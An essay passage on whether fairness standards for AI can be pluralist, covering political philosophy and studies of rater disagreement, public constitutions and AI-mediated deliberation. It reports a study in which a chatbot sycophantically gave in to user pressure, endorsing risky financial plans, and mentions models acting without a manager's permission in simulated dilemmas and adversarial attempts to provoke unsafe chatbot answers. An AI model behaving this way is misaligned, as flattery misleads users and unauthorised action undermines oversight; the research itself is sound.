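This reply relies heavily on the word "reasonable". The consensus includes only people who offer others fair terms of cooperation, keep to those terms if others do, and accept that honest thinkers can reach different conclusions. The bank's owner fails the first condition, so his disagreement doesn't count against the consensus. Rawls includes only people who already regard one another as free and equal, so it is not surprising that they reject the good-families rule. If he had included everyone, there might have been no overlap.

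Defenders can say that Rawls never meant to convince the owner. He wanted to know whether people who share democratic ideals can agree on justice despite their religious and philosophical differences. That question is worth answering, but answering it doesn't refute premise 4, since the owner doesn't share those ideals. The consensus is also too general to settle most technical choices. It covers the constitution and basic matters of justice, and Rawls accepted that several liberal conceptions of justice were reasonable. Someone relying on it could reject the good-families rule but couldn't say whether a lender should equalise precision or error rates.

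### Fair procedures

One could also reject premise 1. People can object to how someone adopted a standard for who should get loans even if they don't have a better one.

The British philosopher Stuart Hampshire, in *Justice Is Conflict* (2000), argued that people will never agree on what a good life or a just distribution is. But every society needs a way to settle disputes, and he thought one rule for settling them fairly applies everywhere, which is to hear the other side. People do the same in private when they weigh the considerations for and against a hard decision. On this view, the good-families rule is faulty if the owner adopted it without giving other applicants a chance to argue against it.

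In the discourse ethics of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, a norm is valid only if everyone affected could agree to it in a discussion where anyone may speak, anyone may question any claim, and nobody is coerced. He held that people who argue seriously already accept these rules, so a person who argues for silencing others contradicts himself.

Hampshire's rule is easier to meet, but it allows almost any decision. The owner could listen politely to excluded applicants for a week and then adopt his rule anyway. To criticise him, someone needs a view about what counts as a good answer to the applicants' arguments, or about which results are unacceptable.

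Habermas avoids this problem by requiring agreement, but real discussions and negotiations often end without it. If the test is what people *could* agree to under ideal conditions, someone has to judge what that is, and each theorist is likely to predict agreement with their own theory. The argument from self-contradiction is also weaker than it looks, because an owner who argues honestly with colleagues about interest rates hasn't promised to justify every rule to everyone it affects.

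The review of Wong's book argues more generally that people don't usually hold their values because a procedure produced them. Someone who thinks ethnic discrimination is wrong doesn't expect it to become right after a fair vote. And "hear the other side" is itself a standard meant to bind everyone. So proceduralists who reject premise 1 probably have to reject premise 3 too, by arguing that a universal procedure doesn't determine a single result.

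A project on the design of public spaces shows how much can depend on the details of a procedure. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) describes how participants proposed 634 concepts for judging these spaces, which workshops reduced to six criteria, including safety, comfort and inclusivity. The project then collected 37,710 comparisons between pairs of generated pictures. The training method required a winner from each pair, so the team used majority voting. People preferred the new model's pictures more often than the old model's, but neutral answers remained common. A neutral answer might mean that the picture shows too little, or that people disagree about what the place should be.

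Mushkani distinguishes a system that produces varied outputs from one whose categories, evidence and evaluation the affected people can change. He accepts simplification if the makers limit its scope, explain it, record known alternatives and dissent, and let affected people revise or appeal it. An outsider can check these conditions without knowing which picture is best, although meeting them doesn't show that the final choice was good.

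### Longino's conditions for criticism

The philosopher Helen Longino asked a similar question about science, namely how results can be objective when researchers' values influence their assumptions. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) and *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), she argues that objectivity depends on how a community handles criticism. The community needs public places for criticism, members who change their views in response, shared standards that critics can appeal to, and equal intellectual authority among members, adjusted for differences in expertise.

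One of her examples concerns ancient stone tools, which many anthropologists had treated as evidence of men hunting. Others, many of them women, suggested that women had made tools for gathering and preparing plants. The stones were consistent with either account, and the criticism exposed an assumption that earlier researchers hadn't noticed. The hospital algorithm that used medical spending as a proxy for need contained a similar assumption, which patients who struggled to get care might have spotted.

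Longino's account gives a reason to reject premise 2, because it treats authority as a matter of degree. A standard that has survived criticism from many perspectives has more authority than one that only a small group has examined, even if nobody has shown that the first holds for everyone.

Longino was writing about science, and her account may not extend to fairness. A club of bankers from good families could publish a journal, carefully answer one another's objections, and still fail her equality condition by ignoring everyone else. On her account, this matters for factual claims because outsiders may notice mistakes that insiders miss. But the owner could let outsiders examine his preference for good families, answer each objection, and keep the preference. The community's shared standards determine whether his answers are good enough, and those standards may be part of the problem.

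Two communities could also meet all four conditions and settle on different standards. This is not a problem for pluralism if both standards are acceptable, but meeting the conditions is not enough to show that they are.

### Sen's partial rankings

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that people can compare options without knowing what perfect justice is. Knowing that the *Mona Lisa* is the best picture in the world doesn't help someone choose between a Dalí and a Picasso. When several standards survive careful scrutiny, Sen proposes ranking one option above another wherever all the standards agree. Where they conflict, the options may remain unranked. This gets around premise 1 for at least some decisions, because the existing standards can jointly rule out an option without a higher standard.

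Suppose a bank is choosing between three lending rules. For each rule, the table gives the gap between two ethnic groups on three measures, in percentage points. A smaller gap is better.

| Lending rule | Approval rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 12 | 4 | 9 |
| Q | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| R | 14 | 9 | 10 |

R ranks last by every standard, so people who disagree about which gap matters most can all reject it. P and Q are harder to compare because Q has the smaller gaps in approvals and precision, while P has the smaller gap in false positives. Choosing Q because it does better on two of the three standards requires the further assumption that they all count equally.

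The difference is visible when the bank weights the three gaps. If they count equally, the totals are 25 for P, 19 for Q and 33 for R, so Q is best because it has the lowest total. If the false-positive gap counts three times as much as each of the others, the totals are 33, 35 and 51, so P is best. P overtakes Q once the false-positive gap counts more than 2.5 times as much, but R comes last whatever positive weights the bank chooses.

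In *Competing narratives in AI ethics*, Watson, Mökander and Floridi (2024) use the economists' term for this relation. One system "Pareto dominates" another if it is better on at least one measure and no worse on any other. Here P and Q both dominate R, and neither dominates the other. Watson and colleagues write that no context-independent method can choose among systems that no other system dominates. They quote the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, who argue that picking such a system commits the chooser to a weighting of the measures, even if it is never stated. If the bank values approvals and precision equally and picks P, it is acting as if the false-positive gap matters at least 2.5 times as much as either.

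More information, such as evidence about how much defaults harm borrowers, might allow the bank to rank P and Q. It might also never be possible to rank them. The bank still has to choose, and if both rules are acceptable, either choice is defensible.

Rejecting R also depends on having P or Q available. If the bank's existing rule has gaps of 20, 15 and 12 points, R would improve on it. For this reason, Watson and colleagues want assessors to compare an AI system with the realistic alternative, often a bureaucracy with faults of its own.

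Now suppose a charity proposes a standard that favours R, arguing that fairness requires lending to more poor people, and R lends to twice as many as P or Q. If the bank admits this standard, R is no longer last on every standard. No rule now ranks above any other, because in each pair, each rule does better on at least one standard. Adding a standard can remove a ranking of this kind but never create one. The bank may still reject R, but only by limiting the weight of the charity's standard, and the charity can dispute that weight.

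If every conceivable standard counted, no option would ever rank above another, because for any rule R someone could invent a standard such as "be as much like R as possible". One protection is to require that a standard apply generally. If the charity believes that lending to poor people is what matters, it has to accept that a rule with even more such loans would be better than R. This requirement exposes a standard made up to save R, but it doesn't exclude a sincere but bad one. The owner, for example, may be willing to put good families first everywhere.

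Sen's own test is whether the reasons for a standard survive open public discussion, including criticism from people far away who don't share local prejudices. The charity's standard would probably pass and the owner's would probably fail. But the pluralist then has to defend the test itself, and a critic can raise the collapse objection again against it.

### Why a relativist might accept the collapse

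A relativist can accept all four premises and question whether the conclusion is a problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) lists Gilbert Harman, Jesse Prinz, David Velleman and Wong among contemporary philosophers who defend some form of relativism, and all of them can still call things wrong.

Kagan explains in *Answering Moral Skepticism* that relativism still allows moral facts. If your society's code forbids killing in self-defence, then under relativism it is a fact that you may not kill in self-defence. Harman compared this to motion. Whether a passenger on a train is moving depends on the frame of reference, but physicists don't conclude that motion is an illusion. In the same way, a critic can truthfully say that the good-families rule is unfair by her society's code.

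A relativist may also lose little in practice. The owner won't give in just because a monist tells him that equality is a universal truth. A relativist can also use laws, boycotts and persuasion, and she can add that she is more honest about where her standards come from. This reply undermines the claim that relativists have to tolerate everything.

Relativism has trouble explaining how moral reformers can be right. If a society's code permits slavery, relativism seems to imply that a member who calls slavery wrong is mistaken. A relativist can answer that codes contain ideals as well as customs, and that reformers appeal to the ideals. This answer works for a country that proclaims all people equal while keeping slaves, but not for one whose ideals also support slavery.

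It is also unclear why a local code should bind anyone. In *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, Velleman considers the statement that female circumcision is permissible among the Kikuyu but not among the Mbuti, which an ethnographer might write as a description. Adding that members conform because they want solidarity or fear sanctions describes them further but gives no moral reason to conform. An employee who hears that society's code forbids the good-families rule can ask why that matters if breaking the code is profitable. Someone can also ask universalists why a universal truth matters, but they can at least say that the employee is making a mistake whatever his society's code.

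### Who sets the limits?

Each pluralist reply relies on limits that somebody has to set, such as the values that people share or the arguments that survive public criticism. The regress objection is that these limits need a justification, which needs limits of its own, and so on without end. If the pluralist ends the regress by declaring some limit true for everyone, they seem to have accepted a universal ground truth after all.

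The same difficulty arose in a recent study of how chatbots handle disagreement. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, wrote conversations in which a user states a contested view and then insists on it without giving new reasons. Raters judged whether the model gave in to the pressure or changed its answer on principled grounds, such as new evidence or a value it hadn't considered. Across 198 conversations, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, moved towards the user's view 73% of the time. The raters classed only 18% of its revisions as principled.

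But calling something "principled" assumes a view about what counts as a reason. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that a strict scoring guide might accept only peer-reviewed evidence, while a more permissive one might also accept lived experience, indigenous knowledge and moral intuition. The same conversation could then get two different scores. They warn that if only researchers write the guide, everyone will be judged by researchers' standards.

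Agreement among raters doesn't remove this problem. In the pilot, the raters agreed too little about what was principled, so the team required them to support a verdict of "principled" with a quotation and to count unclear cases as giving in. Agreement rose to 0.74 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the new rules also made a verdict of "principled" harder to reach, so the low figure is partly due to the guide rather than the model.

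Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest three remedies. Researchers could use a panel that spans the range of reasonable judgements and report a range of scores. They could publish a separate score for each stated outlook. Or they could weight the raters to match the people who will use the system. Each remedy makes the choice more visible, but someone still has to decide which judges are reasonable, which outlooks to include, or which population to match. Matching a population would also give weight to its prejudices in proportion to how common they are.

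The regress does not make every verdict doubtful. In one of their examples, a user plans to put an entire emergency fund into a single cryptocurrency, and the model explains the risk. The user replies that the model is too cautious and that he has done his research, and the model then endorses the plan. Since the user has given no new evidence, experience or argument, strict and permissive guides should both count this as giving in. The case resembles that of lending rule R, which people could reject without settling their other disagreements.

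A pluralist can also admit that some limits are universal. Suppose it is true for everyone that a fair lending rule must give some weight to every applicant's interests. This rules out the good-families rule if the owner gives other people's interests no weight, but it doesn't determine whether to choose P or Q. So the pluralist relies on a universal moral truth, and should say so, but claims that this truth is incomplete.

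A monist can respond by asking why the limits hold. Many diets are good for people and eating sand is bad for them, and a single goal, health, explains both. The limits on fairness might likewise have a single source, such as equal respect. P and Q might then be two ways of serving it, and monism would be right at the deepest level. Wong's theory gives morality two purposes, cooperation between people and coherence within each person, and these can conflict. If there is a formula for trading them off, a monist can claim it as the single principle, but if there is none, pluralism is right even at the deepest level. As far as I can tell, no argument here settles whether such a formula exists.

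Watson and colleagues want an approach to AI that is "relational, not relativist" and avoids the choice between a universal foundation and relativism. They call it sociotechnical pragmatism and intend it as a middle way between the belief that better technology will solve social problems and the belief that AI's risks are unacceptable. The pragmatist starts with a specific problem, states the goal, compares the system with the available alternatives, and makes the trade-offs public. The people affected decide how much error they will tolerate and which goals come first.

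Such a judgement depends on its context, but it can still be wrong. A bank might adopt R to help poor borrowers, then learn from its records that many defaulted and ended up worse off. By its own stated goal, it should change the rule. Pragmatists can treat the limits on acceptable standards in the same way, as rules a community uses for now and revises when they work badly. Courts similarly apply rules of evidence that legislators can later amend. This stops the regress in practice, because people can improve a rule without first proving that it has an ultimate foundation.

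Pragmatism works best when people share a goal. Watson and colleagues describe it as a community's effort to improve a situation that it has decided needs to change. If the community is the owner's club, it may decide that too many outsiders are getting loans, and a rule that keeps them out will then be a success by the club's criteria. To object, the pragmatist has to say that the outsiders belong among the people who decide. Watson and colleagues want different stakeholders to have a voice, but the club's experiments can't show that outsiders should have one. The pragmatist needs that moral claim before the experiments begin.

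## Experiments with raters and groups who disagree

Engineers also have to choose whose judgments count when they collect data. A program that detects abusive comments usually learns from examples labelled by paid raters, so the raters' opinions become its standard. When the raters disagree, engineers typically treat the majority label as ground truth.

Suppose ten raters judge 20 comments that use a nickname for an immigrant group. Two of the raters belong to the group and mark all 20 comments as abusive, while the other eight mark them all as not abusive. The majority label for every comment is therefore "not abusive". A program trained on these majority labels could score 100% on a test scored against the same labels, even though the two raters from the group would say it was wrong about every comment.

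Storing percentages instead of majority labels only partly solves the problem. In another set of 20 comments, each rater could mark four as abusive, with no pattern in who objects to which comments, and each comment could again get two votes. Both sets would then show 20% of raters objecting to each comment. Only the individual ratings show that the same two people objected every time in the first set. Perspectivism means keeping those individual ratings and treating disagreement as information instead of error.

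### Jury learning

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built an early perspectivist system, *Jury Learning*, that lets moderators choose whose opinions count. They trained a model to predict how each person in a large pool of raters would score a comment's toxicity from 0 to 4. A moderator specifies a jury of 12, for example six women and six men, split evenly between four ethnic groups. The program draws raters who fit the description, predicts their scores and averages them. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up and reports the median of their average scores.

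On 5,000 new comments, an ordinary classifier's score differed from an individual rater's by 0.90 points on average, and the jury model's by 0.61. The improvement was largest for Black raters, whose average gap fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version of the jury model that was given only each rater's group memberships had an average gap of 0.81. So most of the improvement came from information about individuals, which suggests that a group's typical opinion is a poor predictor of what its individual members think.

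The team then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries and analysed the 16 usable designs. The original raters were 74% White, and the share of non-White people was 2.9 times as large on the moderators' juries as among those raters. The moderators' juries changed 14% of the program's classifications.

This shows that the choice of raters matters, but it doesn't show which choice is better, because the accuracy figures measure how well the model predicts opinions. Gordon and colleagues defend the method as progress "in the hands of a well-intentioned actor". But a moderator who wanted to allow abuse of immigrants could choose jurors who dislike immigrants, and the model might predict those jurors' verdicts accurately.

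### Safety ratings and later competitions

Most datasets have only three to five raters per item, too few to compare groups reliably. For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues had 123 Americans rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into answering unsafely. After the team removed 19 raters for poor work, each conversation had 104 ratings. About 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

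Safety experts also labelled every conversation, and their label differed from the crowd's majority in 34% of cases. In 30% the experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe", and in 4% it was the other way round. As with the two asylum judges, if each conversation has a right label, either the experts or the crowd were wrong about at least 17% of the conversations. But the two groups may have been answering slightly different questions, because the experts write the guidelines for safety ratings and may have had those rules in mind, while the crowd relied more on their own impressions.

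It is hard to remove careless raters without also removing some sincere disagreement. The 19 raters the team excluded had either worked suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label. Most of them were probably not paying attention, but someone who sincerely believed that a chatbot's words can never be unsafe would also have given the same label 350 times. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that researchers need better ways to tell sincere disagreement from error.

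Researchers have since used such data to test whether programs can predict human disagreement. *SimBench* (2025) tests how well language models simulate people's answers, and includes a second set of DICES conversations with raters from India and the United States. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 15 teams worked with four datasets and could predict the spread of answers to each item, each rater's own answer, or both.

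For one item, four raters judged whether "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" mean the same thing, on a scale from −5 to 5. They answered −1, −3, 5 and 4. The average is 1.25, which is more than two points from every answer.

Individual raters' answers were much easier to predict when there were few raters. In one dataset, four raters each judged all 500 items on whether one sentence follows from another. The best system had an error rate of 12.4%, compared with 34.5% for always guessing the most common answer. In another dataset, 506 raters looked for irony in online replies in nine languages. The best system had an error rate of 28.9%, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common answer.

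The winning team gained a lot from showing its model how each rater had answered before, and almost nothing from adding the rater's demographic details. Another team, using a smaller model, benefited from including raters' nationality and ethnicity, though. Every rater in the final test had also appeared in the training data, so the competition doesn't show whether these systems can predict the views of new people, which a company would need them to do if it wanted to represent its users.

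### Recording beliefs or applying a rule

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue that a dataset's creators should decide in advance what they want from raters. In descriptive annotation, raters report their own beliefs, as in a survey. In prescriptive annotation, raters apply one belief that the creators have written into guidelines, whether or not they share it. A researcher studying attitudes to hate speech needs descriptive data, while an engineer enforcing a website's rules needs prescriptive data.

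To show the difference, the team gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 people. The first group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. The second used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Agreement corrected for chance (0 = chance, 1 = perfect) |
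|---|---|---|
| Personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Raters agreed far more when they had the detailed guidelines, while the short definition produced no more agreement than asking for their personal feelings. This is good evidence that people can apply a detailed rule consistently, but it isn't evidence that the rule is right. A rule that classed every post mentioning a religion as hateful might produce even more agreement.

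A written rule can still protect a minority better than a vote does. If the guidelines class the immigrant nickname as abuse, the eight raters who find it harmless should mark it as abusive too. This only works if the people who write the guidelines know about the nickname and take the objection seriously. Röttger and colleagues warn that guideline writers may overlook minority beliefs if marginalised people have no part in the writing. The writers can use descriptive data to find out who objects to what, but they still have to decide which objections to accept.

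Written rules are also easier to challenge than a majority's unstated opinions, at least if people can tell which rule led to a label. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that datasets usually lose this information, and proposes recording the guideline behind each label.

### A chatbot constitution based on public votes

Anthropic, an AI company, and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project tried letting the public write the rules for a chatbot. They used Constitutional AI, which trains a language model to follow a list of written principles. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), they recruited 1,002 American adults, who proposed principles on a website called Polis and voted on one another's proposals. The participants submitted 1,127 statements. The team screened each one before it went to a vote, removing duplicates, nonsense, and irrelevant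 or hateful statements, which left 275. Participants cast 38,252 votes in total.

The team chose statements that had support in both of two groups, rather than those most popular overall. Software sorted participants into the groups by their voting patterns, and each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other. The cut-off was about 0.72. Suppose the groups contain 65% and 35% of the participants. A statement with 98% support in the larger group and 60% in the smaller has 85% support overall, but it scores 0.59 and fails. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74 and passes.

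*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring protects the smaller group from the larger one, but not a minority inside either group. If disabled people made up 5% of each group and all opposed a statement that everyone else supported, the statement would score 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.90, and easily pass. The scoring rule would therefore have allowed participants to neglect disabled people, although the public principles actually put more emphasis on accessibility for them than Anthropic's own did.

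The team then trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. They measured bias with questions that don't contain enough information to answer. For example, a question might mention a man and a woman and ask which is bad at maths. The right answer is that there is no way to tell, and a model that picks the woman is relying on a stereotype. The model trained on the public's principles had a lower bias score in all nine categories tested, including disability, and the two models were about equally good at maths and language.

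This is encouraging, but the experiment had only one model of each kind, so chance in training could explain part of the difference. The nine results also aren't independent, because a model more willing in general to answer "it doesn't say" will do better in every category. The experiment did not directly test whether either model followed its principles. According to *C3AI* (2025), nobody had yet investigated how far such models follow any particular principle.

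More surprisingly, the public model's answers to political survey questions matched Americans' opinions less well than the other model's did, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every political group. Huang and colleagues think this was because the public model declined to give an opinion more often. The participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, which is different from one that shares their opinions.

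The experiment left two important decisions to people other than the voters. The team removed hateful proposals before the vote, so the result can't show that voters would have rejected them. The public also approved each principle separately, without saying what the chatbot should do when two of them conflict. Huang and colleagues write that such trade-offs need much more human input.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI tried public consultation. In 2023 it funded ten teams to design ways for the public to take part. Moats and Ganguly (2025) reviewed the programme in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*. They found that the projects shared several largely unspoken assumptions, and suggested that other kinds of participation might have to come from outside the technology industry.

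### Agreement through an AI mediator

Participants on Polis vote on statements but do not discuss them. Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, a system that helps small groups write a joint statement. It is named after the philosopher who tied valid norms to uncoerced agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in Britain, usually in groups of five.

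Each member of a group privately writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system counts these predicted rankings as votes to select the leading drafts. The members then rank those drafts, criticise the winner, and vote on revised versions.

Members preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators were ordinary participants with some training and a cash incentive, so this doesn't show that the machine would beat a professional. Some members also changed their own opinions. The gap between the share of a group on one side of a question and the share on the other grew by about eight percentage points on average, which is roughly one person changing sides in every fifth group of five. When people only read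 one another's opinions, without a mediator, the gap didn't change.

The statements took minority opinions into account. Minorities made up 29% of the divided groups on average, and in an analysis of the text, their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% after the criticism. People's opinions still moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29 to 32% of discussions, depending on the sample, and the minority in 20 to 26%.

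The team also ran an online assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit did not change.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, discuss how to include far more people and warn that a system seeking approval from thousands might produce short, bland statements. One solution would be to divide 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, find common ground at each table, and then combine the tables' statements. This could hurt a minority of 100 people, whose view could disappear from every statement if one of them sits at each table. If they sit together, ten tables' statements will include it. *Habermolt* (2026) addresses a different limit, the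 time people spend reading and writing, by having AI representatives deliberate for them.

### Whether agreement justifies a standard

Suppose five landlords discuss whether a landlord may refuse to rent to immigrants, and all endorse a statement that he may. Each had an equal say, and the statement accurately expresses their views. An immigrant looking for a flat still has an obvious complaint, because the five agreed to a rule that burdens someone else.

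Adding an immigrant to the group would help but might not be enough. The group could compromise on a statement that landlords may refuse immigrants if they give a reason. That would be better for the immigrant than the first statement, but still unfair. Tessler and colleagues recognise in their 2024 article that the machine can turn harmful opinions into a harmful statement. They tried to avoid this by choosing questions unlikely to provoke offensive comments, so the experiments provide little evidence of what the machine would do with a prejudiced group.

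People can also endorse a statement without accepting its conclusion. The team suggests that some may do so because the statement describes the group's disagreement fairly. Some critics question the goal of agreement itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that Habermas did not think people should steer a discussion towards consensus.

Agreement carries weight on some questions. If most users want a chatbot to be friendly and concise, that is almost reason enough to make it so, because the users are the people affected and their preferences are what matter. Majority support is a much weaker reason to let the chatbot repeat stereotypes about people who had no vote. Questions such as the voting age fall in between, because the people affected disagree but need a common rule. A fair procedure can give those who voted against the result a reason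 to accept it, even if they still think it is wrong and continue to argue against it.

### Three ways for a model to be pluralistic

A chatbot doesn't always have to give one group's answer. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) lists three targets that Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished in 2024: Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism. To see how they differ, suppose that 70% of a country's people think it is acceptable for landlords to refuse immigrants as tenants, and a user asks a chatbot whether that is fair.

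| Form of pluralism | What the model does | Its answer about the landlord |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents the range of reasonable answers together | Includes the majority's view if the developer counts it as reasonable |
| Steerable | Answers from a viewpoint that someone chooses | Approves or objects, depending on the viewpoint |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population does | Approves 70% of the time |

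The first form takes its name from the Overton window, the range of opinions that people consider acceptable in public debate. Its weak point is that developers have to decide which opinions are "reasonable". If they judge by popularity, they will include the majority's prejudice and might exclude a very small minority's objection. If they use a moral test, they have to defend it. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes listening to legitimate stakeholders, defined as groups whose welfare, rights or responsibilities a decision materially affects. This definition gives immigrants a say, but landlords are affected too, so it doesn't rule out a landlord's prejudice.

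A steerable model would let an immigrant and a prejudiced landlord each get an answer that suits them. This seems fine when a novelist wants to write a convincing bigot, but worse when a letting agency wants a reason to reject applicants. The developer can forbid some viewpoints, but then needs a standard for choosing which ones.

Distributional pluralism preserves the views of the 30% who object, which a majority label would erase. It is the right target for predicting a survey, but a strange one for giving advice, because luck would determine whether a tenant is told that the refusal was fair. Participants in Huang and colleagues' study asked for impartiality, which suggests that they did not want this.

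All three forms also require models to answer consistently. Libert and colleagues put nine leading models in simulated jobs that involved a moral dilemma, such as whether to stop a chemical leak without a manager's permission. Rewording the situation without changing any relevant fact shifted how often a model took a given action by up to 99 percentage points. If a model approves of the landlord 70% of the time under one wording and 10% under another, any match with the population's approval rate is a coincidence.

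### Arrow's theorem

Groups that need a single decision have to combine their opinions somehow. For his 1951 theorem, the economist Kenneth Arrow considered methods that take each person's ranking of three or more options and produce a ranking for the group, and asked for five things:

- The method works whatever rankings people have.
- The group's ranking is consistent, so if X is above Y and Y is above Z, then X is above Z.
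- If everyone ranks X above Y, so does the group.
- The group's order of X and Y depends only on how people rank those two, not on what they think of Z.
- No one person's ranking always decides the result.

No method can guarantee all five. Majority voting between pairs of options shows the difficulty. Suppose a third of a group ranks three statements X, Y, Z, another third ranks them Y, Z, X, and the rest rank them Z, X, Y. Two thirds prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X, so the majority preferences form a cycle. If a tie-break rule chooses X and somebody then withdraws Y, Z beats X by two to one and becomes the winner, although nobody has changed their mind about X or Z.

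The theorem applies to the Habermas Machine, which combines rankings. Its voting rule stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, but the choice between two drafts can still depend on which other drafts are available. A language model writes the drafts, so it can influence the result even if it predicts everybody's rankings perfectly.

The theorem doesn't apply to several other methods. A majority vote between two labels, such as "abusive" and "not abusive", can't produce a circular ranking, and neither can the score in Collective Constitutional AI, which measures support for each statement separately. Sen's approach avoids the problem by leaving some options unranked. A model with distributional pluralism doesn't combine opinions into one ranking.

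The theorem also does not apply to methods that average scores, such as the jury model, because scores show how strongly people feel as well as what order they prefer. But averaging assumes that one person's 4 means the same as another's, and people can exaggerate their scores to get their way. Tessler, Evans and colleagues prefer rankings partly for these reasons. An earlier version of their system could add up everyone's predicted preferences or consider only the most dissatisfied member, and choosing between those rules requires a judgment about fairness.

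Yes-or-no labels have a similar problem when a rule connects them. Suppose the guidelines class a post as hateful if it insults a protected group and is meant to cause harm. One rater thinks the post meets both conditions, one sees only the insult, and one sees only the intent to harm. Each condition gets two votes out of three, so a majority vote on each condition makes the post hateful. But only one rater thinks it meets both conditions, so a majority vote on the final label makes it not hateful.

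Some options can be better than others even when the vote among them is circular. If statement X stereotypes immigrants and statement Z does not, the circular vote is no reason to think that X is acceptable.

### Disagreement and the right answer

People often disagree about questions that have a right answer. Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which three professional fact-checkers were unanimous about only half of the web pages they checked. Whether a page gives the correct election date doesn't depend on what the fact-checkers think, so their disagreement shows only that checking is difficult. Raters could disagree about whether a comment is abusive for a similar reason. The eight who found the nickname harmless may not know its history.

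A better test would give raters the relevant facts, the arguments on each side and plenty of time, and see whether they still disagreed. The Habermas Machine supplied some of the arguments but no expert evidence, and people spent only about 15 minutes on each question. If raters still disagreed after the better test, that would give some support to Wong's view that more than one morality can be justified. A moral realist could reply that prejudice also persists among well-informed people. The experiment couldn't settle that dispute, because the raters' answers don't provide a standard for deciding whether the remaining disagreement was due to prejudice.

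## Surveys and interviews on what people consider fair

Besides having raters judge individual comments, researchers can ask people directly which fairness criteria they prefer. So far, the most popular criterion has varied between studies. If nearly everyone preferred equal error rates, for example, engineers would at least have a popular answer to the COMPAS dispute.

### Comparing two algorithms

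Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, recruited 200 people on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Half judged tools for predicting crime and half tools for predicting skin cancer. In each test, participants saw ten imaginary people, the true outcome for each, and the predictions of two equally accurate algorithms, then said which algorithm was more discriminatory. A program chose each new test based on the participant's earlier answers, so 20 tests were enough to find the fairness criterion that best fitted that person's choices.

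The candidate criteria were demographic parity, equal accuracy, equal precision and equal false-negative rates. Demographic parity fitted 80% of participants in the crime scenario and 73% in the cancer scenario, and no other criterion fitted more than 4%. The team had predicted that most people would want equal error rates for crime and equal accuracy for cancer.

Demographic parity is also the easiest criterion to check by eye, because it only requires counting the predictions. The team therefore ran a smaller version, with 20 people per scenario, that displayed the gaps on all four criteria. Demographic parity still fitted the choices of 17 of 20 people in the crime scenario, but only 9 of 20 in the cancer scenario. So ease of counting may explain part of the cancer result, though probably not much of the crime result.

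Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning*, asked 502 Americans to compare two flawed models for deciding who gets bail. Each model treated Black and white defendants equally in one respect and unequally in another. One pair looked like this:

| | Model X (worse-off group / other group) | Model Y (worse-off group / other group) |
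|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61% / 61% | 53% / 79% |
| Wrongly refused bail | 45% / 24% | 35% / 35% |

More participants preferred Y (56.8%) than X (18.2%) when Black defendants were the worse-off group, and the figures were similar when white defendants were worse off. Harrison and colleagues conclude that people care more about equal false-positive rates than equal accuracy. But Y is also more accurate overall if the two groups are the same size (66% versus 61%), so some participants may have chosen it for that reason.

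Participants also chose between equal false-positive rates and equal chances of getting bail (demographic parity). When white defendants were worse off, 47.4% preferred equal false-positive rates and 15.8% preferred equal chances of bail. When Black defendants were worse off, neither option had a clear lead. In nine of the study's twelve versions, participants showed no statistically significant preference, and at least 24% favoured each option.

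Demographic parity won easily in the study by Srivastava and colleagues but at best tied with equal false-positive rates in the one by Harrison and colleagues. Harrison and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from how the studies displayed the models. The options also differed, since the first study's main experiment did not include equal false-positive rates among its four criteria. The first study asked which algorithm was more discriminatory, while the second asked which model people would prefer to see in use. Those questions can get different answers, since 39% of the bail participants rated at least one model as having little or no bias but also as not very fair. One of them explained that wrongly refusing bail to 35% of both races was unbiased but still seemed like a lot of mistakes.

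### Dividing a loan

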